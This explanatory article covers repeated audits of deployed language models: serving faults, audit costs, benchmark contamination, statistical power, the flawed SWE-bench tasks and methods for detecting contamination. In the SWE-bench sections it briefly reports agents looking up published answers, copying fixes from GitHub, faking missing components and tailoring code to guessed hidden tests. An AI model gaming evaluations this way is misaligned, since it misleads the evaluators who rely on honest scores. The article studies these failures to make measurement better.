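# Designing cheap, contamination-resistant evaluation suites for repeated audits of deployed language models

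## Why deployed models are audited repeatedly, and what an audit costs

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most users don't have a copy of the model. They send requests to an endpoint, the address through which a provider serves the model, and pay by the token. Developers usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model. A benchmark is a large set of items, each consisting of a question or task and a rule for marking the answer. The scores describe the model on the day of the test. A repeated audit tests the same deployed service at intervals to check whether it still behaves as it did. The auditor may be a customer, a researcher, a public body or the provider itself.

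Full benchmarks are poorly suited to repeated audits. Many cost hundreds of dollars per run, some cost thousands, and their questions leak into the training data of later models. Auditors have therefore turned to probe suites, which are small sets of items they can afford to run often, and to questions that developers have not seen. How small a suite can be while still giving an informative score depends partly on money and partly on statistics.

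### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by Sam McAllister, describes three separate faults in the company's serving systems that made its Claude models answer worse in August and early September 2025. The first, a routing error that began on August 5, at first sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a version that could take in much longer texts. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second fault, which began on August 25, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The third was a compiler fault that most clearly affected Claude Haiku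 3.5.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on its status page, dates the Sonnet 4 routing fault from August 5 to September 4. For most of that month, nobody at the company knew the cause. According to the postmortem, the first complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback, and engineers began to investigate only in late August, when the complaints persisted and grew more frequent.

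Anthropic was running evaluations throughout, but they missed the decline "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes," as the company put it (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model that writes one bad line of code and then corrects it still passes the test. McAllister added that each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, that privacy rules kept engineers from reading the conversations that had gone wrong, and that the company had no clear way to connect user reports to recent infrastructure changes. Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on its production systems.

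Dilution probably mattered as well. If a misrouted request was ten percentage points less likely to get a right answer (an invented figure), the average score would have fallen by 1.6 points at the 16% peak, and by less than a tenth of a point in the first three weeks, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted. Individual users could still be badly affected because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The choice of endpoint mattered even more. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An auditor testing Claude Sonnet 4 through either service would have had almost no chance of seeing the routing fault.

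A second episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept losing track of the reasons for its actions. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt, the instructions a provider places ahead of the user's request, to make answers shorter. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but engineers later removed lines from the prompt and tested the result on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The API, the direct interface that developers use,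 was unaffected throughout, so an audit of it would have correctly found no change while Claude Code users had a worse product.

### What can change behind an endpoint

The most obvious thing that can change is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions changes through fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Providers do not always announce such changes. While building a shared testing system for AI agents, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that some providers swapped weights behind an unchanged endpoint name (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025).

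Numerical precision can change while the model stays nominally the same. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to serve but may reduce quality. The effects of precision can be subtle, as Anthropic's compiler fault shows. The serving software chooses each token by ranking the candidates by probability and sampling from the top of the list. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and parts used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different candidates highest, and an approximate ranking routine sometimes dropped the most probable candidate altogether. This happened only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, so an auditor who sent each item once might easily have missed the fault.

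System prompts change more often than weights and cost less to change. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X, because of rogue employees or bad updates.

The harness, the software that sends items to a model, gives it tools and collects its answers, can also fail. Claude Code contains a harness built by the provider, and the spring 2026 faults were largely in that harness. Auditors' own harnesses break too. An update to OpenAI's API removed one parameter for two of its models, which stopped several of the agent programs that Kapoor and colleagues were running. Such programs can also fail silently, which lowers the score even though the model has not changed.

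Routing decides which copy of a model answers a request. It can vary even without an error like Anthropic's, because some intermediaries pass requests on to several hosts. Kapoor and colleagues found that one of these, OpenRouter, could by default serve differently quantized versions of a model under a single name. An auditor comparing results from a week apart might then be comparing two hosts.

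### The bill

The yearly cost of model use in an audit programme is a product of six numbers:

cost per year = items × samples per item × tokens per answer × price per token × audits per year × endpoints

Suppose an auditor runs a 200-item suite every week and asks each item three times. Each answer uses 4,000 tokens, including the question and the model's reasoning. At an average price of $10 per million tokens, that is four cents an answer, so one audit of one endpoint costs 200 × 3 × $0.04 = $24. Auditing four endpoints weekly for a year costs $4,992, which a small research group could afford.

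Agent tasks make audits more expensive, because an agent works through many steps with tools and may use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $163, or $3.26 a task, for one run of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. At that median, weekly runs on four endpoints would cost about $34,000 a year with one attempt per task and more than $100,000 with three. The cost per task ranges from $0.08 with the cheapest model to $32 with the most expensive, a 400-fold difference.

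The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the best-documented example of an expensive evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average, but the average cost of an evaluation ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark because they estimated it would cost about $20,000. They could afford only one run of most configurations, so they could not measure how much those scores would vary between runs.

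Those figures date from 2025. Ndzomga found that a single run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost as much as $2,829. For the newest models, *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of $26,000 for testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark, at the model's most efficient reasoning setting. A complete run of the paper's own daily suite across its models costs less than $50. The single-token checks of Chauvin and colleagues cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also use only the model's output.

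Audit bills are growing even though the price of a given level of AI performance is falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured both trends using data from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, while the price of running the best model of the day on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year. The cost of a run is the price of a unit of computation times the amount the model uses, and the best models use far more. In the paper's illustration, the unit price falls tenfold but one more percentage point of performance takes a hundred times the computation, so the record-setting run costs ten times as much. These estimates are rough, and the uncertainty range for SWE-bench Verified includes no price decline at all.

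Auditors benefit little from falling prices. A customer can switch to a cheaper model that has the ability they need, but an auditor has to test the model the provider serves. Gundlach and colleagues also found that developers of proprietary models rarely change a model's price after release, with exceptions such as OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of o3. The cost of an audit is therefore likely to stay flat for months and then jump when a new model replaces the old one.

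An audit also requires people to write the items, check the answer key and keep the harness working. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared system, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. If the auditor replaces the questions every round, the work of writing them recurs too.

The number of items is the easiest factor to cut. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed, which removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents. The smaller set was much less reliable for predicting the agents' actual scores when the agents differed from those used to choose the tasks. The ranking may be enough for a leaderboard, but someone following one model over time needs the score.

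### How test questions leak

Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to test items or their answers during training, so that its score overstates its ability on new items. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that contamination is widespread. One survey it cites found contamination of up to 45% on commonly used benchmarks. Another group wrote a private counterpart to GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, and found that accuracy was up to 13% lower on it for some popular model families.

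The most obvious way for test questions to enter training data is scraping, because developers gather nearly all the text they can find online, including public benchmarks. Developers can filter out known test sets, but copies spread to forums, code repositories and derived datasets, where the wording may differ. A filter that looks for matching text will miss a paraphrase, a translation or a synthetic question that another model based on the original. Distillation may spread the contamination further, since a model trained on a contaminated model's answers can learn what that model memorized.

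Auditing can also contaminate a suite, even one kept off the internet. Every item auditors send to an endpoint arrives on the provider's servers as readable text, and the provider may log it. Whether anyone later trains on the log depends on the provider's terms and its conduct, and outsiders can rarely check its conduct. The risk grows with audit frequency. In the hypothetical budget above, each item would reach each endpoint 156 times a year.

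Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions. If they build several candidate versions and release the one with the best reported score, they select partly for ability and partly for luck on those items. The score then overstates performance on new items, as it would with contamination, though this is not strictly contamination. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues note that developers also choose which results to release, which adds to the problem. In one case they give, outside testers measured 65.22% for Google's Gemini on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where Google had reported 71.8%. Differences in prompting could account for some of that gap. Whatever the cause, an auditor who wants a baseline should measure it with the same harness that will run the later audits.

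Agents with web access can find answers during the test. On AssistantBench, a web-research benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents located the published answer on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face or in a research paper. After paying for the runs, they also discovered that one of their agent programs had real test questions among its worked examples.

If a model memorized part of a suite before the first audit and its weights have not changed since, contamination inflates both scores, and the effect mostly cancels out when they are compared. But a model that has since trained on the items will appear to have improved, and the apparent gain may hide a real decline. Memorized items are also poor at detecting decline, because a model that recalls an answer may keep giving it after it has become less able to work the problem out.

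Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but cannot learn from. The publisher would run each question through a reference model and release, instead of the text, the intermediate numbers the model needs to continue from that point. Other models would need those numbers mathematically translated into their own internal format. An outside auditor could not use this method on most commercial endpoints, which accept text and do not let customers load a model's internal state.

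### How small a change a test can show

Let p be the chance that the model gets an item right. A single answer counts as 1 or 0, and its variance is p(1−p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in a measured score, is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

For a model that gets 80% of items right, a 100-item test has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. Another 100 items of the same kind could well give 75% or 85% with no change in the model. An auditor needs four times as many items to halve the standard error.

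That formula combines two kinds of luck. The auditor happened to pick these 100 items from all the similar ones that might have been on the test, and a different choice would have been somewhat easier or harder. The model, for its part, does not always give the same answer to the same item. Suppose that in a large pool of items the model always gets 70% right, always gets 10% wrong, and gets the remaining 20% right half the time. Its true score is 80%. Of the total variance of 0.16 per item, 0.11 comes from differences between items and 0.05 from the model's varying answers. If the auditor draws n items and asks each one k times, then

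variance of the score = (0.11 + 0.05/k)/n

Sampling more answers per item reduces only the error from varying answers. With 100 items, that error starts at 2.2 points and falls, while the error from item choice stays at 3.3 points however often the auditor repeats the items.

Repeated audits can avoid the larger error term, which comes from the selection of items. If an auditor uses the same items each time, any luck in the selection affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference between them, leaving only the error from variation in the model's answers. If the auditor uses new items each time, the difference includes both kinds of error from both audits.

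The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a test would catch with a stated probability. A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of catching a real change. Under that standard, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between two scores. The table applies this calculation to the invented pool, at four cents an answer.

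| Design of each audit | Answers | Standard error of the difference | Minimum detectable effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new items, asked once | 100 | 5.7 points | 15.8 points | $4 |
| Same 100 items, asked once | 100 | 3.2 points | 8.9 points | $4 |
| Same 100 items, asked 5 times | 500 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points | $20 |
| Same 100 items, asked 20 times | 2,000 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | $80 |
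| 1,000 new items, asked once | 1,000 | 1.8 points | 5.0 points | $40 |
| 6,300 new items, asked once | 6,300 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | $252 |

A single run of 100 items cannot reliably detect a two-point change, which is a difference of two answers, because the twenty items that the model gets right about half the time typically move the total by about 2.2 answers from one run to the next. If the model got two points worse, a comparison of two single runs on the same items would flag the change about one time in ten, barely more often than the one time in twenty it would flag an unchanged model. Even with a perfectly known baseline, the minimum detectable effect would fall only to 6.3 points. The 200-item weekly audit, with three samples per item, lowers it to 3.6 points. Precision is expensive for agents, since 2,000 attempts at the median $3.26 each would cost $6,520 per audit.

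By the same arithmetic, if a developer tested ten equally good versions once each on the same 100 items and published the best result, that result would be more than three points too high on average.

The formulas behind these numbers treat answers as independent. Real services break this assumption when they use sticky routing, because a fault can then affect a whole session or miss it, so the real error may be larger. A fixed suite can show that the model has changed on those 100 items, but the size of that change is a good estimate for other work only if the items represent that work well.

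More frequent audits produce more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly audits of one unchanged endpoint would produce two or three false alarms a year, and weekly audits of four would produce about ten. Lowering the rate to 0.1% nearly eliminates false alarms but raises the minimum detectable effect by about half.

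## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: public tests that stopped measuring progress

Asking more questions reduces random error, but it does not fix leaked questions or incorrect marking. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI coding ability for about eighteen months, and it had both faults. In February 2026, OpenAI urged developers to stop reporting scores on it and to use SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later, it withdrew that advice because about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

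### How a SWE-bench task is built and marked

On the code-hosting site GitHub, a user reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue", and a programmer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues turned these public records into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, that changed the project's test files and that made at least one failing test pass. According to the SWE-bench website, 2,294 tasks remained.

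A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of tests that the harness runs on the model's change. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the human fix, and they check that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

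This makes marking automatic, but the programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to make them fair to other solutions. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these problems, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

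They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that the issue never mentioned. For example, one task from the code-checking tool pylint is to add support for Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for behaviour that the issue did not request. One task from the mathematics library sympy came from a pull request that fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three even though the model sees only one. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

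The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 found hard, and the 82 problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share of flawed tasks could be higher, because choosing tasks that o3 failed will mostly turn up tests that are too strict. o3 would probably have passed every time on tests lenient enough to accept a poor fix. Even 82 impossible problems would cap an honest score at 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

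GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from around Django 4.1 and decided to add it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. For every task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests. GPT-5 then questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview across 15 turns, and could change its approach after each answer. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away the solution. Staff reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published.

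All three models had memorized some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a Django task from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed by a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. The Gemini case is the hardest to explain as good guessing, because the model was given only a task's ID and returned details of the description, the new pattern for checking usernames and the exact line numbers of the change.

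These examples prove exposure, but OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many tasks each model had been exposed to or how many points that exposure added. Its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure is plausible, but the examples alone do not establish it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that gives some idea of how large the effect could be. On two older sets of short programming problems, models did 32–62.5% better on the problems that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also easier.

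### The recommended replacement

The data company Scale AI launched SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 and described it as a harder and more contamination-resistant benchmark (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). It has a public set from 11 projects, a held-out set from 12 others and a commercial set from 18 start-ups' private codebases. The tasks can take a professional hours or days, and people added requirements to the original issues so that solvers would know what the tests checked. Scale AI reported that every model it first tested scored below 25%.

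When OpenAI recommended the public set in February, it had some evidence that contamination was less severe there. The same questioning method found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete fix. But a day after the announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks that found faults in the tests. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so a solution that still required an address could pass. In another task, the original programmers had made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied their mistaken tests, so a model that implemented the feature correctly would fail.

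Scores on SWE-bench Pro climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1% of the public set).

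OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds: tests that were too strict, instructions that left out requirements, tests that checked too little, and instructions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, in which the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little, which engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and agents in 4.1%.

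If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, the top-scoring model, which passed about 587 (80.3%), must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could account for about 69 of those, which leaves at least 36 that the model passed by guessing what the tests checked for, remembering the fix or looking it up.

The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June, according to The Decoder, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories. After the firm replaced it with another benchmark, OpenAI's Codex tool with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

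OpenAI now recommends neither benchmark and has not named a successor. It advises developers to examine SWE-bench Pro results carefully, and it wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind. Working engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, and Pigott kept 76 of them private. Before release, each marking program had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to the unchanged code. For nearly half the tasks, the program also had to correctly mark alternative, lazy or deliberately deceptive solutions. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, so the benchmark can still measure improvement.

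Ganhotra wants benchmark publishers to release an audit trail with every score, including what reviewers removed and how the score changes on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI did not do this in either audit. It published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task, so others could not simply remove the bad tasks and recalculate the scores.

### Leakage, faulty marking and saturation

Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired the public set in October 2026, and their work helps to separate the causes of a misleading score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking every fault that two AI-assisted audits had flagged. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task had to solve it from the new text alone. They never changed a test to make it agree with an instruction. They repaired 391 tasks, discarded 89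 and released 642.

That makes 480 of 731 tasks repaired or removed, or 66%. This isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 30%, because the two figures count different things. More than half the repairs (228) dealt with the grading setup or the environment, and many of these only stopped the harness from running irrelevant tests.

Faulty marking had made the models look worse than they were. On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and failed four. Part of the rise from 80.3% reflects newer models, but the repairs clearly mattered. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any system in the old version, and all the leading systems now solve 15. With the marking fixed, the benchmark was saturated, meaning the best models had almost no room left to improve on it.

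Leakage inflated scores at the same time. During the repair work, one leading model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the engineers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Dan and colleagues now cut off all network access except the connection to the model, and mark each solution in a fresh copy of the software. The fresh copy is needed because some agents that could not download a missing component made a fake one. Neither measure stops a model from remembering a fix it saw in training, and the fixes are older than the models tested.

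In a repeated audit, a task that no answer can pass, or that any answer can pass, costs money on every run and contributes no information. Leakage can change the score when the model hasn't changed. For example, the score may jump if a harness update gives the agent access to the web. Faulty marking also increases the advantage from leakage, because a model that has seen the original fix can use a function name that the tests require but the task description doesn't mention.

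Saturation is less of a problem for detecting decline than for ranking new models. Dan and colleagues suggest using the repaired set as a regression test, in which any failure on a task that all recent systems solve deserves investigation. Random error is small near the ceiling. A score of 99.4% on 642 tasks has a standard error of only 0.3 points. But a strong model may become noticeably worse and still solve easy tasks. Token use is another obstacle. The open-weight model Kimi K3 used between 1.3 and 2.6 million tokens per solved task, depending on the harness, so a full run takes roughly one billion tokens. An auditor could run a small sample of SWE-bench Pro instead, as the tracking site MarginLab has done, but it would be better to draw the sample from the repaired version.

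### Checking a public test for contamination

An auditor might keep a convenient public benchmark and check each new model for contamination. OpenAI's questioning method can prove that a model saw a task, but a model that cannot recite a fix may still have learned from it. A negative result is therefore informative only if the check had a good chance of finding any contamination. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) calculated what a check needs to have that chance.

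Suppose the auditor takes some measurement for each item, such as how improbable the model finds its wording. For items the model never saw in training, the measurements follow a distribution P₀. For items it did see, they follow P₁. If a fraction α of the benchmark was exposed and the auditor draws items at random, the measurements follow a mixture of the two:

Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

Let e be the difference between the average measurements for exposed and clean items, divided by the standard deviation for clean items. Exposure shifts the benchmark's average by α × e standard deviations. The random error in an average over m items is 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift is α × e × √m times as large as the error. To limit false alarms to 5% and catch 80% of real cases, that ratio must be about 2.486. Solving for m gives the number of items the auditor needs:

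m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

With e = 1 and a tenth of the benchmark exposed, m is (2.486/0.1)², or about 618 items. Halving the exposed fraction quadruples m. A check of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified could not reliably detect exposure below about 11%, or 56 tasks. With a 100-item probe suite, a quarter of the items would have to be exposed for the check to detect it reliably.

A better measurement can increase e, but only up to a limit set by how much P₀ and P₁ differ. Shihab and colleagues show that as long as the two distributions overlap, the number of items needed still grows with the square of 1/α. Exact recitation is an exception. A model that had never seen the Django task would almost never produce the correct line numbers, so one answer containing them is enough to detect contamination.

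To see what values of e are realistic, the same researchers trained a very small model, Pythia-160m, on ordinary text mixed with 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Each question appeared four times. Compared with matching training runs without the questions, exact copies produced a separation of about 1.01, paraphrases 0.70 and questions with their words shuffled 0.44. Exposure to the answers alone produced no detectable separation. The table uses these values in the formula, with 1.01 rounded to 1.

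| Share of benchmark exposed | Items needed, exact copies (e = 1) | Items needed, paraphrases (e = 0.70) | Items needed, shuffled words (e = 0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99 | 202 | 511 |
| 10% | 618 | 1,261 | 3,192 |
| 5% | 2,472 | 5,045 | 12,769 |
| 1% | 61,800 | 126,000 | 319,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. They apply only if the auditor already knows the average for clean items. If the auditor has to estimate it from an equally large set of clean items, both sets must be twice as large. Shihab and colleagues also tried the formula on nine combinations of small models and texts that had passed their validity checks. It was supposed to give an 80% chance of detection, but the actual chance ranged from 1% to 74%. Simulating the statistical test on control items gave better sample sizes. An outside auditor of a commercial model usually cannot do that, because it requires matched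 sets of items that the model is known to have seen and not to have seen.

Finding good comparison items is difficult even when the training data is public. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading detection methods on 25 models. They gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing yes or no at random.

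One detection method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect items with items the model has not seen. It worked well when the two groups came from the same source and differed only by chance. Benchmark creators often publish separate training and test questions that could serve as the two groups, but these may differ in difficulty or style. The method wrongly indicated that all three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading benchmark. This problem is called distribution shift, where a difference between two sets of questions can be misread as a sign of memorization.

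Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to write artificial items, so it doesn't need real unseen ones. A model trained on only 2,000 texts wrote such poor imitations that a simple classifier could tell them from the originals without any information from the audited model. When Zarzecki and colleagues used imitations from a generator trained on nearly all the available text, correct results rose from 12 of 32 to 23 of 32, but most benchmarks are too small to train such a generator.

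The third method, CoDeC, places another item from the same dataset before the one it is testing. The extra example usually helps a model predict unfamiliar text but may interfere with its predictions of text it has memorized. CoDeC could distinguish broad types of data, but it gave nearly the same scores to questions a model had trained on and similar questions it hadn't.

All these methods need logprobs, which many commercial services withhold. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind CoDeC to services that return only text. The model is prompted for the next token at a chosen point in a document, once with related documents placed before the passage and once without, and each answer is compared with the real text. The document is probably new to the model if the added context mostly corrects mistakes, and probably memorized if it mostly makes correct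 answers wrong.

The extra context changes the model's answer at only about a tenth of positions, so testing every token would waste most of the money. Lau and colleagues test 16 positions per document, chosen from wording that the document shares with the added context. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 short requests. On 11 open models with known training data, a dataset the model had seen scored higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time. CoDeC reached 96% with access to logprobs, and the best earlier text-only method in the comparison reached 73%. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so differences in style or subject may have made them easier to tell apart from the seen ones.

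The method has not yet worked on the commercial models that auditors most need to check. It requires the auditor to write the beginning of the model's answer, which some providers no longer allow for newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 still allowed it, but 93% of their replies without added context sounded like an assistant talking instead of continuing the document, and the results were unusable. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the method did not clearly separate older datasets from new ones from 2026. MMLU, which has been public for years, scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models. Lau and colleagues think this is because strong models already predict such familiar text almost perfectly, so the added context can change very few answers.

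## tinyBenchmarks: estimating a full benchmark score from 100 questions

Even a public benchmark with reliable scoring and no leaked questions may cost too much to run often. MMLU, a broad knowledge test, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber et al., 2024) showed that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full MMLU score with an average error of about two percentage points. Much of the later work on small probe suites extends this method or disputes how much it saves.

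Past results let an auditor test a new model on fewer questions. Hundreds of models have already answered every question in the popular benchmarks, and their answers show which questions are hard and which ones the same models tend to get right. An auditor can use that record to choose which questions to ask the new model and to predict how it would answer the rest.

### How the method works

Maia Polo and colleagues started with a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per model and one column per item. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking, the table covered 395 models on MMLU and the five other tests. They built the method using three quarters of the models and tested it on the rest.

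They then fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to the table. IRT comes from educational testing. It predicts the chance of a right answer from the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the item:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the item's difficulty, and α is its discrimination. At any given ability, a higher β means a lower chance of a right answer. Discrimination sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. If α is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well on the item, so the answer is little help in estimating ability. When αθ equals β, the chance of a right answer is 50%.

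One number may not describe a model well, since some models are better at mathematics and others at recalling facts. The method therefore allows several abilities, so θ and α become lists of equal length, and αθ becomes the sum of the products of matching entries. Nobody defines the abilities in advance; the software looks for the values that best explain the table. tinyBenchmarks tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the number that best predicted held-out answers.

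The next step is to choose the items. Each item's α and β values define a point, and items that test similar abilities at a similar difficulty lie close together. K-means clustering divides the points into 100 groups. The item nearest the centre of each group becomes its representative, or anchor, and its weight is the share of the benchmark's items in that group. An anchor that represents 280 of 14,000 items has a weight of 0.02.

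The auditor runs the new model on the anchors only and makes two estimates of the full score. One is the weighted average of the anchor results. For the other, the auditor finds the θ that best explains the model's answers, uses the formula to predict its chance on every item it was not asked, and averages the observed and predicted results together. The final estimate is a blend:

estimate = λ × (weighted average) + (1 − λ) × (observed and predicted results)

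λ = b² / (σ²/(4n) + b²)

In the second formula, b is the typical error of the IRT predictions, σ² is the variance of a single answer and n is the number of anchors. The 4 is a rule of thumb, included because anchors should give a less noisy average than random items. The blend relies mostly on the predictions when there are few anchors, because the weighted average is then noisy, and mostly on the model's actual answers when there are more.

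### A ten-item example

Suppose a benchmark has ten items in three clusters, and that past results gave these (invented) parameters:

| Cluster | Items | α | β | Weight of its anchor | Chance of a right answer if θ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 96% |
| Medium | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Hard | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 29% |

The auditor asks one item from each cluster. The new model gets the easy and medium items right and the hard one wrong, so the weighted average is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, or 80%.

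The auditor estimates θ by finding the ability that makes these three answers most likely. Because α is the same for every item, this is the ability at which the three predicted chances of a right answer add up to two, the number the model got right. This happens at θ = 1.1, where 0.96 + 0.75 + 0.29 = 2.00. At that ability, the model's expected number of right answers on the seven unasked items (four easy, two medium and one hard) is 4 × 0.96 + 2 × 0.75 + 0.29 = 5.63. Adding the two observed right answers gives 7.63 out of ten, or 76%.

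If σ² is 0.2 and b is 0.05, λ is 0.13 and the blended estimate is 77%. With 100 anchors, λ would be 0.83.

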